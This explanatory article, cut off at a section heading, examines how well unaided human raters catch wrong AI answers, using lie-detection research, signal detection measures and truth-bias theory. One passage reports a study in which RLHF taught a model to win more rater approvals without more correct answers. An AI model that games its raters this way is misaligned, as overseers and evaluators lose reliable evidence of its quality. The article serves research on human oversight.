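# How many wrong AI answers can an unaided human rater catch? Lie-detection accuracy as a baseline

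## Scoring a rater who judges answers right or wrong

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge the models' answers. Some ratings are used in training to change how a model answers, and others in evaluation to measure how good it already is. Raters accept some wrong answers in both cases, and anyone who relies on the ratings needs some idea of how many.

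An unaided rater has only the question, the answer and their own knowledge, with no sources, tools, critiques or second opinion. Psychologists have long studied people in a similar position. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled experiments in which people had to tell lies from truths "with no special aids or training", and found them correct about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. That figure is a natural starting point for estimating what unaided raters will miss, but it is easy to misuse because a percentage correct can leave out most of what an evaluator wants to know.

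Lies also differ from wrong answers. Levine (2014), writing about human speakers, counts a message as deceptive only if there is some intent, awareness or purpose to mislead, so a person who states a falsehood in good faith has not lied. An answer is wrong if a trusted check, such as an expert's key or a suite of software tests, shows it to be incorrect, whatever the cause.

### How ratings become rewards and scores

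The best-known use of ratings in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

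Most often the rater sees two answers to the same question and marks which is better, on a scale that may have five or eight steps. Other interfaces ask for a score from 1 to 5 or a thumb up or down on a single answer. The public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) collects comparisons of two answers from its visitors to evaluate models against each other. A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is right. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, in which case the rater prefers the less incorrect one. To find out how many wrong answers a rater misses, an evaluator needs the rater to accept or reject each answer separately.

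Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trace how a rater's errors reach the model. The developer wants correct answers, but establishing correctness typically takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, and that costs too much to do at scale. So the developer collects the verdicts of individual raters working against the clock. Even those are too slow for the training itself, which runs on a cheap automatic stand-in derived from them, and the stand-in inherits the raters' weaknesses. In one of the experiments, Wen and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences. Raters then approved its answers to reading questions more often, by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely rose. An evaluator with only the approvals to look at would have reported a better model.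 (These raters were not strictly unaided, since they had the passage in front of them and three minutes to consult it.)

Collecting more ratings averages out noise, but it doesn't remove habits that most raters share. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats human preferences as noisy, partial observations of an underlying standard. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has more noise and less bias than judgements from AI models, but he also lists several shared habits, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the user.

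Finding out late that raters make too many errors is also expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs roughly $500,000. A typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth, when most of the batches have already arrived. An estimate of the raters' errors is therefore most useful before the first batch.

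### The four outcomes

Suppose a rater accepts or rejects each of 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. These invented numbers are enough to define every rate an evaluator needs.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All answers | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all answers that are wrong, here 10%. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The *pass rate on wrong answers*, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, the remaining 40%. The *pass rate on right answers* is the share of right answers that the rater accepts, 810 out of 900, or 90%. The *approval rate* is the share of all answers that the rater accepts, 850 out of 1,000, or 85%.

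The rater approves 85% of the answers, although 90% are right. The rater rejected 90 right answers and accepted 40 wrong ones, and these errors partly cancel in the approval rate. An evaluator who knows what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers the rater accepts can correct for them. The rater's acceptances are also more trustworthy than the rejections. Just under 5% of the 850 accepted answers are wrong, but 90 of the 150 rejected answers were right, so most of the rejections are mistakes, even though the rater plainly has some skill.

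### Skill and leaning

A rater can catch more wrong answers by getting better at telling them from right ones, or by accepting fewer answers of either kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of signals against noise, measures these two effects separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the theory's uses, and rating answers has the same form.

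In the theory's terms, each answer gives the rater an impression of rightness, which may be strong or weak. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but both kinds vary, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The rater sets a cut-off somewhere on the scale and accepts whatever lies above it. The rater's skill is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′, read "d-prime":

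d′ = z(pass rate on right answers) − z(pass rate on wrong answers)

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve to its left. So z of 50% is 0, because half the curve lies on either side of the middle, while 84% gives about +1 and 16% about −1. (In Excel, z is NORMSINV.) For the rater in the example, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25, which makes d′ about 1.5. A rater who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones passes both at the same rate and has a d′ of 0.

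Values of d′ are hard to picture, as Stanislaw and Todorov admit, but they can be converted into the expected share of correct picks if the same rater saw one right and one wrong answer side by side and had to pick the right one. That share is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2, or about 86% for a d′ of 1.5. The rater's willingness to accept answers doesn't affect it, because a forced choice involves no cut-off. A rater who accepts 40% of wrong answers can therefore look quite dependable in the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF.

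Leaning has a measure of its own, c, which is the distance of the cut-off from the point where the two curves cross:

c = −½ × [z(pass rate on right answers) + z(pass rate on wrong answers)]

Zero means no leaning, and a negative value means a leaning towards "accept". The rater in the example scores −0.51. If this rater became stricter but no more perceptive, and moved the cut-off to the neutral point, d′ would stay at 1.5 and the catch rate would rise from 60% to 78%. The rater would also reject about 200 of the 900 right answers, up from 90. The catch rate therefore depends partly on instructions and incentives, not only on d′.

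Sometimes the researcher sets the cutoff for accepting an answer. Wen and colleagues asked their raters how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps of 25 points from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. If they had required 100%, the same replies would have produced an equal or higher catch rate.

Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in leaning, and remedies based on that diagnosis would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see faults. If raters start catching fewer wrong answers, their manager would likewise need to find out whether their leaning or their ability has changed before paying for more training.

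d′ is unaffected by a rater's leaning toward accepting or rejecting only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and checking this takes graded ratings rather than accept-or-reject verdicts. Equal width is doubtful for AI answers, since the wrong ones may range from obvious blunders to errors that only a specialist would notice. That is a good reason to record the two pass rates alongside any d′ computed from them. In a small sample, a rater may also reject every wrong answer, which makes the pass rate 0% and leaves z without a finite value. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of accepted answers and 1 to each total before dividing, which turns 0 out of 10 into 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%.

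Readers comparing papers should also check which items each paper treats as the "signal". Stanislaw and Todorov list lies as the signal in lie detection, so a "hit" is a lie caught. If right answers are the signal, a hit is a right answer accepted. Switching the signal from wrong answers to right ones leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

### When wrong answers are rare

The rater in the example correctly judged 810 right answers and 60 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 87%. Someone who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would be more accurate, at 90%, despite catching none of the wrong answers and having a d′ of 0.

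The cause is the base rate. Percentage correct is a weighted average of two quite different abilities:

percentage correct = (share of right answers × pass rate on right answers) + (share of wrong answers × catch rate)

When wrong answers are rare, the catch rate has almost no weight. The same rater, with the same two pass rates, gets very different marks on different sets of 1,000 answers:

| Base rate | Rater's percentage correct | Percentage correct for accepting everything | Wrong answers the rater lets through |
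|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 200 |
| 10% | 87% | 90% | 40 |
| 1% | 89.7% | 99% | 4 |

For these pass rates, the break-even point is a base rate of one wrong answer in seven, about 14%. Below that rate, a rater who reads carefully scores lower than one who marks every answer right without reading it. A company that paid raters by percentage correct would therefore give them a reason to stop looking for errors when errors are rare.

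Lie-detection experiments show the same dependence in real judges. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the proportion of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of .61, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. The formula gives a straight line if the judges' two pass rates stay the same as the mix changes, and the line slopes upwards whenever they are better at accepting truths than at catching lies.

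Percentage correct is still adequate for comparing experiments in which half the items are false, because accepting everything then earns only 50% and both abilities count equally. Most lie-detection research uses that design. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, 343 of the 384 groups of judges saw half lies and half truths. Across the 207 groups for which they could calculate both measures, percentage correct and d′ ranked the groups almost identically, with a correlation of .988.

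Bond and DePaulo's 54% is the plain average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, so it can mislead when applied to a set of AI answers that are mostly right. Many pairs of rates have that average. One group of judges might accept 54% of truths and catch 54% of lies, while another might accept 88% of truths and catch 20% of lies. Suppose both groups keep those rates when judging 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The first group is correct on 54% of the answers and lets 46 wrong ones through. The second is correct on 81% and lets 80 through. A usable baseline for raters therefore has to state accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers separately, along with the proportion of wrong answers in the set they will judge.

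## Choosing a starting figure from lie-detection experiments

Lie-detection research can supply separate accuracies for true and false statements, because the researchers know which statements are lies. Nearly all the usable numbers come from Bond and DePaulo's collection, which covers 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The evaluator has to get the share of wrong answers in a particular set of AI answers from another source.

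### The standard experiment

Researchers ask some people, the senders, to lie or tell the truth, and then present their messages to other people, the receivers, who judge each one to be a lie or a truth. The subject matter varies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) draws on published sets of statements in which people gave opinions of their friends, reviewed hotels or denied having cheated. In the typical study in Bond and DePaulo's collection, 41 receivers judged 16 messages, half of them lies. Each message came from a different stranger and lasted about 52 seconds. The receivers could usually both see and hear the sender. Most receivers were college students, and only about one group in eight had any special incentive to judge well.

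Bond and DePaulo's rules for including a study fit the unaided rater quite well. They excluded experiments in which judges received training or hints about what to look for, already knew the sender, or had polygraph records or other systematic aids. The judges had to decide immediately, with no time to gather more information.

The documents date from 1941 to 2005, and 73 of the 206 were unpublished. Accuracy was nearly the same in published (53.2%) and unpublished (53.8%) work, so there is little sign that journals distorted the result by favoring certain findings.

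### How often the judges were right

In 292 groups, judges sorted messages into lies and truths, and the average group got 53.98% right. Group scores ranged from 31% to 73%, but the middle half lay between 50% and 58%. Part of that spread is luck, since small groups making few judgements sometimes do very well or very badly. After Bond and DePaulo removed the variation that comes from testing different judges, a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points remained between studies. They attribute the occasional report of 70% accuracy mostly to chance, because such results come from tests with few messages and from only some of the judges or tests in a study.

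For 207 of the groups they could also calculate accuracy on truths and lies separately:

| | Judges marked it true | Judges marked it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 61% | 39% |
| Lies | 52% | 48% |

If lies are treated as the wrong answers, the catch rate is 48% and the pass rate on wrong answers is 52%. (The paper's abstract gives 47% for lies, but the text gives 47.55%.) The judges marked 57% of all messages as true, although only about half were. Their mean d′ was 0.24. A judge with that d′ who saw one truth and one lie side by side would pick the truth about 57% of the time, compared with 86% for the imaginary rater in the previous section, whose d′ was 1.5.

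More recent judges have done no better. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded 200 videos, each student giving one true and one false account of a news event. People who judged the videos online were not much better than chance, even with an incentive to guess correctly. *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* reports 394 verdicts, of which 52.3% were correct. Autistic and non-autistic participants believed similar shares of the truths (68% and 70%), but autistic participants believed more of the lies (74%, compared with about 55%). In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), human accuracy was indistinguishable from chance.

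### Why psychologists can call this ability "nontrivial"

Bond and DePaulo describe people's average ability to tell lies from truths as "nontrivial", even though people are wrong 46% of the time. They base this on Cohen's d, which is a different statistic from d′. For judges who made lie-or-truth decisions, they subtracted the share of lies marked as true from the share of truths marked as true. In the table above, that gap is about nine percentage points. They then divided the gap by a standard deviation, where possible the standard deviation of individual judges' scores. The result across the literature was roughly 0.40, which ranked above the 60th percentile in a compilation of 474 lines of research in social psychology.

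The nine-point gap is therefore large compared with the differences between judges and respectable by the standards of social psychology, but it is small in absolute terms. d also depends on the length of the test. If each judge sees eight truths, luck gives their scores a standard deviation of about 17 points, and a nine-point gap is about half of that. With 800 truths per judge, luck would contribute less than two points, so the same gap could produce a much larger d even though the judges were no better at detecting lies. So an evaluator can't use d to work out how many falsehoods will get through.

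The comparison of response formats is more useful to someone designing a rating task. Judges who rated honesty on a scale with several points had a slightly lower d (0.34) than those who chose between "lie" and "truth" (0.41), so a finer scale does not seem to reveal any ability that the two-way choice misses.

### Conditions closest to rating text

Most of these judges watched videos, whereas raters read AI answers. If seeing and hearing the speakers helped the judges detect lies, 54% would be too high a starting figure for text.

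Reading a transcript instead of hearing the sender does not seem to make lies harder to detect. Bond and DePaulo found 50 studies that varied the medium. In ten direct comparisons, people who read a transcript told lies from truths better than people who saw the sender without sound. Readers did not differ significantly from people who heard the sender, with or without a picture. The useful cues were mostly in the speech, and a transcript preserves its words. People who saw only the picture averaged 50.5% correct, about what they would get by guessing.

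In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026), participants judged statements presented as video with sound, sound alone or transcripts. The medium made no significant difference to their accuracy, although the researchers had expected the video group to do worst.

The medium's effect on how often people judge messages to be true is less certain. In five of the older comparisons, people who read transcripts believed fewer messages than people who watched and listened. That would put readers' share of "true" verdicts somewhat below 57%, but the 2026 experiment found no significant effect of the medium on credibility either. The older result rests on very few comparisons, so it gives no strong reason to adjust the starting figure.

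A prepared statement resembles a finished piece of text more closely than an improvised reply does. In 15 studies that varied how long senders had to prepare, judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when the messages were prepared, and they found prepared messages slightly more believable. Both effects were below 0.15 standard deviations. When Bond and DePaulo compared accuracy across studies, without this controlled variation, it was nearly the same with preparation (53.7%) as without (53.2%). Any correction for preparation would therefore lower the expected catch rate only slightly.

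Familiarity with the sender has a clearer benefit. In 21 controlled comparisons, judges who had already seen or heard the sender were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. A rater who works through hundreds of answers from one model might gain something similar. Familiarity may also make judges more trusting. Across studies, judges with prior exposure marked 58.4% of messages as true, compared with 56.1% for those without it, so some of the gain may come from accepting more truths. People also believed senders more when talking to them than when watching from outside, but were no better at telling their lies from their truths.

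Professional experience does not seem to justify a higher figure. The collection includes 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, experts and non-experts judged the same messages. The non-experts were more accurate by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference well within chance.

Across separate studies, experts were correct slightly more often than non-experts, at 54.5% against 53.3%. Most of that advantage disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies, such as the medium and the senders' preparation. The experts were more sceptical, however, and marked 52% of messages as true, compared with 56% for non-experts. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) likewise summarises the evidence as showing that expertise does not significantly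 improve detection. These professionals were experts in dealing with liars, but usually not in the facts in dispute. The comparison therefore does not estimate how much a chemist's subject knowledge would help in judging chemistry answers.

### Differences between judges and between speakers

*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) found hardly any difference in people's ability to spot lies, so an evaluator is unlikely to do much better than the 54% average by hiring exceptional judges. The paper pools 247 samples and corrects for the spread that luck produces. After this correction, the standard deviation between judges in the percentage of lies detected was below one point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people, and the outcome of a judgement depended most on how credible the liar was.

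Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his own research, that accuracy is slightly above chance because a small proportion of people lie so badly that they usually give themselves away. Most people lie quite well, and some come across as honest and others as doubtful whether or not they are telling the truth. For most speakers, he argues, an honest manner has no relation to actual honesty.

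A few bad liars would be enough to explain 54% accuracy. Suppose judges catch every lie the bad liars tell and guess at random on all other messages. If half the messages are false, the judges reach 54% when bad liars tell about one lie in six.

If most people find the same speakers believable, they will tend to miss the same lies, so a second judge adds less than an independent one would. A catch rate also depends on the set of messages. The same judges who catch 48% of lies in one set could catch far more in a set with more bad liars.

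### The veracity effect

Judges lean towards believing, so they are more accurate on truths than on lies, a difference Levine calls the veracity effect. The Park–Levine probability model predicts overall accuracy with the weighted average from the previous section. With Bond and DePaulo's rates, accuracy is 48% when every message is a lie, about 60% when nine in ten are true, and 61% when all are true.

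Bond and DePaulo made a similar estimate of roughly 60% accuracy where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everyone does. They added that it holds only if people are no more suspicious where lying is common, which they doubted. People have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars can choose trusting targets. The straight line that Levine, Clare and colleagues found suggests that judges' pass rates stay fairly constant when an experimenter changes the mix of lies and truths, but it is weaker evidence about settings whose reputation people already know.

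Levine and Serota (2025) reanalyzed the 2006 collection in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*. They drew on truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless they have reason to doubt it, and focused on truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of giving judges equal numbers of truths and lies. Markowitz and Levine point out that tests with this even mix contain far more lies than everyday communication does.

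Bond and DePaulo explain the leaning by a double standard. People excuse their own lies as minor and practical, but imagine other liars as guilty and tormented. Few real liars look like that, so judges tend to believe them. Judges are also reluctant to call a statement a lie, because that implies the speaker is a liar. The 57% figure may understate how trusting people are outside the laboratory because, as Bond and DePaulo observe, people accept much of what they hear without reflection, while an experiment forces them to consider whether each message is true.

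### What an approval is worth

If 100 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong, and raters approve right answers as often as these judges believed truths and wrong answers as often as they believed lies, the raters will approve 549 of the 900 right answers (61%) and 52 of the 100 wrong ones (52%). Of the 601 approved answers, about 91% are right, which is a little over one percentage point higher than the 90% for all 1,000 answers.

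Approval has so little effect because raters approve right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The ratio of the two approval rates is 61 to 52, or about 1.17. Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio, whatever the odds were beforehand. Here it raises them from 9:1 to about 10.6:1.

Rejection tells the evaluator just as little. The raters reject 399 answers, and 351 of those are right. The table gives the same calculation for other base rates:

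| Share of answers that are right | Share right among approved answers | Share right among rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 45% |
| 80% | 82% | 76% |
| 90% | 91% | 88% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

The first row can be checked against real judgements. In 187 groups that saw equal numbers of truths and lies, Bond and DePaulo found that 54.1% of the messages judges marked as true were in fact true.

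Requiring several raters to approve each answer would help only slowly. At this level of skill, getting from 90% to 99% would take unanimous approval from about fifteen raters, and fewer than one right answer in a thousand would receive it. The raters' errors would also have to be independent, which the research on credible speakers makes unlikely.

### Which figure to carry forward

An evaluator who knows only the 54% accuracy figure is likely to mistake it for a different measure. It is too high to use as the catch rate, since the judges caught 48% of lies. It is also far too low to use as the share of approved answers that are right when most answers in the set are right.

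Using the two pass rates, 61% on right answers and 52% on wrong ones, avoids these mistakes. Combined with a base rate, they give the catch rate, the approval rate and the value of an approval. They are the natural choice for an evaluator who knows nothing about how strict the raters will be.

However, strictness varies a great deal. Across Bond and DePaulo's studies, the catch rate for lies had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so values from 35% to 60% were ordinary. Groups that caught more lies also tended to believe fewer truths (a correlation of −.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how strict the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. The share of messages that a group believed had almost no correlation with its percentage correct (−.008).

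Markowitz and Levine found an extreme version of this pattern with language models as the judges. Four models judged 700 written statements, sometimes after retrieving passages from the literature on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the theories and 54.6% without, and it differed little between theories. The share of statements judged true, however, ranged from 32% under one theory to 88% under another. Although these judges were not human, the result illustrates how much guidance can change a judge's tendency to answer "true" with little change in accuracy.

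An evaluator who knows roughly how often the raters accept right answers should therefore carry forward the d′ of 0.24 and work out the catch rate from it. The formula for d′ in the previous section gives these values:

| Pass rate on right answers | Pass rate on wrong answers | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 59% |
| 61% | 52% | 48% |
| 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 85% | 15% |
| 95% | 92% | 8% |

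The second row matches the average judge in the lie-detection studies. The fourth may better describe raters who seldom reject an answer. If they accept 90% of right answers and are no more perceptive than these judges, they will catch 15 of 100 wrong answers, far fewer than the 48 an evaluator might have planned on. When 10% of the answers are wrong, the share of approved answers that are right hardly changes from row to row, ranging from 90.3% to 91.7%.

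A more optimistic starting point doesn't change the result much. A study one standard deviation above the average would have an accuracy of about 58.5%, or a d′ of 0.43 if the judges favor neither "truth" nor "lie". Raters with that much skill who accept 90% of right answers would catch about 20% of the wrong ones.

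## Deciding what carries over from lies to wrong AI answers

The catch rate of 48% and the d′ of 0.24 come from people judging strangers who might be lying. Those figures apply to people reading AI answers only if the same causes limit their accuracy. Deception researchers give three causes: lies contain few reliable signs of deception, people tend to believe what they are told, and judges in experiments usually can't check the facts.

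### How little a lie shows

In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 120 studies of 158 possible cues to lying. A cue is any feature of a message that a judge could use to tell true from false. Most of the 158 had little or no connection with lying. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the 26 that researchers had studied at least ten times. Eighteen of them, including eye contact, smiling, pauses and the length of the reply, did not differ reliably between lies and truths. The two largest differences, each 0.30 standard deviations, were that liars gave fewer details and sounded less sure.

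With a difference of that size, a judge who relied on detail alone and set the cut-off halfway between the average lie and the average truth would be right only about 56% of the time. The real effect may be smaller, because findings about cues tend to shrink as studies accumulate. In Levine's example, the difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths was 2.26 standard deviations in a 1981 meta-analysis and 0.21 in the 2003 one. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that small studies and the selective publication of striking results may have greatly inflated many published effects.

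Most of the eight cues that differed reliably between lies and truths belong to the voice, face or body, so a written answer can contain only the amount of detail and the wording of uncertainty. But the missing cues were weak, which fits the earlier finding that people who read transcripts detected lies about as well as people who listened.

### The lens model

Judges might do badly because they look at the wrong cues, or because even the right cues reveal little. An evaluator needs to know which, because teaching judges better cues could help only in the first case. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated the two explanations with the lens model. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised this model for judgements based on uncertain signs, such as a doctor's estimate of the chance of cancer from a patient's symptoms.

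The model places the cues between the speaker and the judge and gives each cue two correlations. Its *validity* is its correlation with actual lying, and its *utilization* is its correlation with the judge's verdict of lying. For the number of details, the validity is −.20 and the utilization is −.37. Liars tend to give fewer details, and judges are right to suspect people who give few, but they rely on this cue more than its validity justifies.

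To handle many cues at once, Hartwig and Bond used a formula that breaks accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

Accuracy is the correlation between actual lying and judged lying. The predictability of lying is the correlation between actual lying and the best statistical prediction of it from the cues. The predictability of verdicts is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the best statistical prediction of them from the same cues, and it falls if judges are inconsistent or respond to something outside the list of cues. The match is the correlation between the two predictions, and it is high if judges give the cues roughly the same relative weights as the best prediction of lying does.

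Hartwig and Bond estimated the predictability of lying at .36, from 59 groups of speakers, and the predictability of verdicts at .63, from 30 groups. They took the overall accuracy of .21 from earlier research, which gave:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Hartwig and Bond could not measure the match of .93 directly, so they divided .21 by the product of the other two numbers. That step is valid only if what the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to what they fail to explain about the verdicts. When Hartwig and Bond instead assumed the small relationship typical of other research with the model, the match fell to between .73 and .86. Even the lower value means that judges weigh the cues largely as they should.

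Judges' errors therefore come mostly from weak cues. A perfectly consistent judge who gave every cue its ideal weight would reach an accuracy of .36. If the cues revealed every lie, judges who used them as imperfectly as real judges do would reach about .59. For comparison, Hartwig and Bond cite a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, in which the cues predicted the truth with a correlation of .80 and people's average accuracy was .56.

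For single verdicts, pass rates of 61% on truths and 52% on lies correspond to a correlation of only about .09, so the .21 does not measure their accuracy. The lens model helps explain the errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

The predictability term is most likely to change for AI answers, because the rater is looking for signs of error, which can be much stronger than signs of lying. For example, an impossible date or a sum that doesn't add up is a highly valid cue for a rater who notices it.

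### Answers that never seem incompetent

Hartwig and Bond's tables also show which impressions make people suspect a lie:

| Impression of the speaker or message | Correlation with judged lying | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Ambivalent or internally inconsistent | .49 | .19 |
| Plausible | −.47 | −.11 |
| Uncertain in voice | .43 | .14 |
| Detailed | −.37 | −.20 |
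| Logically structured | −.34 | −.16 |
| Making eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

People in surveys usually say that liars avert their eyes, but eye contact influenced judgments of lying less than most other cues did. Judges mainly suspected speakers who seemed incompetent, inconsistent or implausible. Across 57 cues, the average absolute correlation was .25 with judged lying and .09 with actual lying. Judges hardly ever got the direction of a cue wrong, but they overestimated its strength.

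Judges' verdicts were linked most strongly to how competent the speaker seemed. Seeming competent had almost no link with honesty, although this finding rests on only three studies with 90 speakers. A polished AI answer seldom seems incompetent, because it is usually orderly, detailed and consistent in tone whether or not it is correct. A rater therefore gets few of the impressions that made judges suspicious of human speakers.

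Polish probably leads raters to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Suppose it raised the pass rate on right answers from 61% to 75% while d′ stayed at 0.24. The catch rate would then fall from 48% to 33%. The 75% is only an illustration, because no lie-detection study measured this shift, but there is good reason to expect a shift in that direction. Later sections cover the research on ease of reading and confident tone.

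### Truth bias as a default or as an estimate

Judges in lie-detection experiments also tend to believe what they hear or read, for reasons unrelated to the particular message. Two theories explain why, and they have different implications for what an evaluator should tell raters.

In Levine's truth-default theory, listeners passively presume honesty and don't consider that someone may be lying unless something triggers the thought. If the trigger is strong enough to pass a threshold, they search their memory or surroundings for evidence. Levine regards the presumption as useful on balance because it makes communication efficient and is usually correct, though it occasionally lets a lie succeed.

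Street (2015), in *ALIED*, proposes the adaptive lie detector account, in which people have no default tendency to believe others. They combine information about the particular statement, such as a confession or a lack of detail, with what they know about statements of that sort, such as "salespeople often lie to me". The weaker the information about the particular statement, the more they rely on this general knowledge. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so believing a stranger is a sensible guess when nothing in the message indicates whether the stranger is lying.

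Street therefore predicts that the leaning will reverse where people expect lies, and he gives police officers as an example. He also cites experiments in which people leaned towards disbelief as quickly and easily as towards belief, which is hard to explain if belief comes first and doubt takes extra effort. His main complaint about truth-default theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended. Anything that leads to a verdict of "lie" can be labelled a trigger afterwards, so the theory is difficult to test. Levine and Street (2024) compare their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and conclude that the proposed mental processes are very different but many of the predictions about behaviour are the same.

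### Telling raters to expect errors

Under truth-default theory, warning raters that some answers are wrong can trigger suspicion. A mild warning may not reach the threshold for suspicion, and so change little. A strong one makes raters suspicious and leads them to look for evidence, but unaided raters can look only in the answer and in their own memory.

Under Street's account, how much a warning changes raters' judgments depends on the error rate it leads them to expect. If they had expected 20% of answers to be wrong, a warning that 5% are wrong could make them more accepting. A warning that 60% are wrong should make them lean towards rejection. Either warning should matter least for answers that raters can judge from their content.

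The earliest evidence fits both theories. In 1990 McCornack and Levine found that warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias without removing it. Kim and Levine found the same in 2011. Suspicious judges caught more lies but disbelieved more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Truth-default theory can explain the remaining bias as a presumption of honesty that the warning weakened but did not remove. In Street's account, the judges may still have expected more truths than lies.

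Levine and Street describe the adaptive account as a form of Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts from the expected share of lies and adjusts it for the evidence. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 0.24 does this perfectly, expects 10% of answers to be wrong, and wants as many correct verdicts as possible. The rater should reject an answer only if it is more likely wrong than right. With such weak evidence, practically no impression is bad enough to outweigh nine-to-one odds that the answer is right, so the rater accepts every answer, including the wrong ones. If the same rater expected 60% to be wrong, the best policy would be to reject about 96% of the wrong answers and 94% of the right ones.

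More skill reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The imaginary rater from the first section, with a d′ of about 1.5, would catch 78% of wrong answers with a neutral cut-off. If that rater expected 10% of answers to be wrong and tried to maximise correct verdicts, the catch rate would be about 25%. Real people don't calculate like this, and in experiments they called only 57% of messages true. Still, telling raters that errors are rare, even if it's true, may lower the catch rate.

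The way raters work through an answer can also change how strict they are. In *The source of the truth bias*, Street and Masip (2015) showed 83 students 12 speakers who each answered three questions about a filmed theft. The students gave a verdict after every answer, knowing that each speaker lied in all three answers or in none. They judged 61% of speakers honest after the first answer and 54% after the third, but they got no better at telling liars from truth-tellers. The decline also appeared when the answers were played in reverse order, so the speakers were not simply becoming less convincing.

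Later experiments in the same paper found no link between the decline and how much time people had to think. The last experiment supported a different explanation, that people believe a statement if it seems internally consistent. Raters who judge an AI answer paragraph by paragraph might become stricter in the same way. If they mostly check for consistency, they will still accept an answer that contains one mistake and is consistent with it throughout.

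The truth bias may also be weaker for AI answers than for people's statements. Judges' reluctance to call a speaker a liar should matter less, since a rater who marks an AI answer as wrong accuses nobody. Levine describes the honesty default as occurring when humans communicate with other humans, so his theory doesn't directly cover machines. Raters also know that their job is to find errors. But raters who have seen a long run of correct answers have good reason to expect another, and Street's account would then predict a stronger bias than the laboratory's 57%. Because these influences have opposite effects, we can't tell from the experiments how strict a particular group of raters will be.

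### How people discover real lies

In most experiments the judge has only the message. Outside the laboratory people can learn from other sources, which seem to account for most of the lies they discover. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021) describe a study in which Park, Levine and others (2002) asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had found out. Most had relied on something other than the speaker's behaviour, such as physical evidence or what another person told them. This kind of information often arrives only after the conversation is over.

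The study relied on students' memories and could include only lies they had eventually discovered, so it can't measure the share of all lies that people detect. It does suggest that people find lies mainly by comparing what someone told them with something they know independently.

An unaided rater must approve or reject an answer on the spot, from the text alone. The rater can't ask other people or wait for evidence, which are the methods the students used most often. In this respect, the laboratory judge is a better model for the rater than someone detecting lies in everyday life.

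Raters may already know facts that help them judge an AI answer. The lies in the experiments were often about private matters, such as a speaker's real opinion of a friend, where the judge had no way to know the truth. AI answers are more often about subjects a rater may know, such as chemistry, history or computer code.

### The case that 54% is too low

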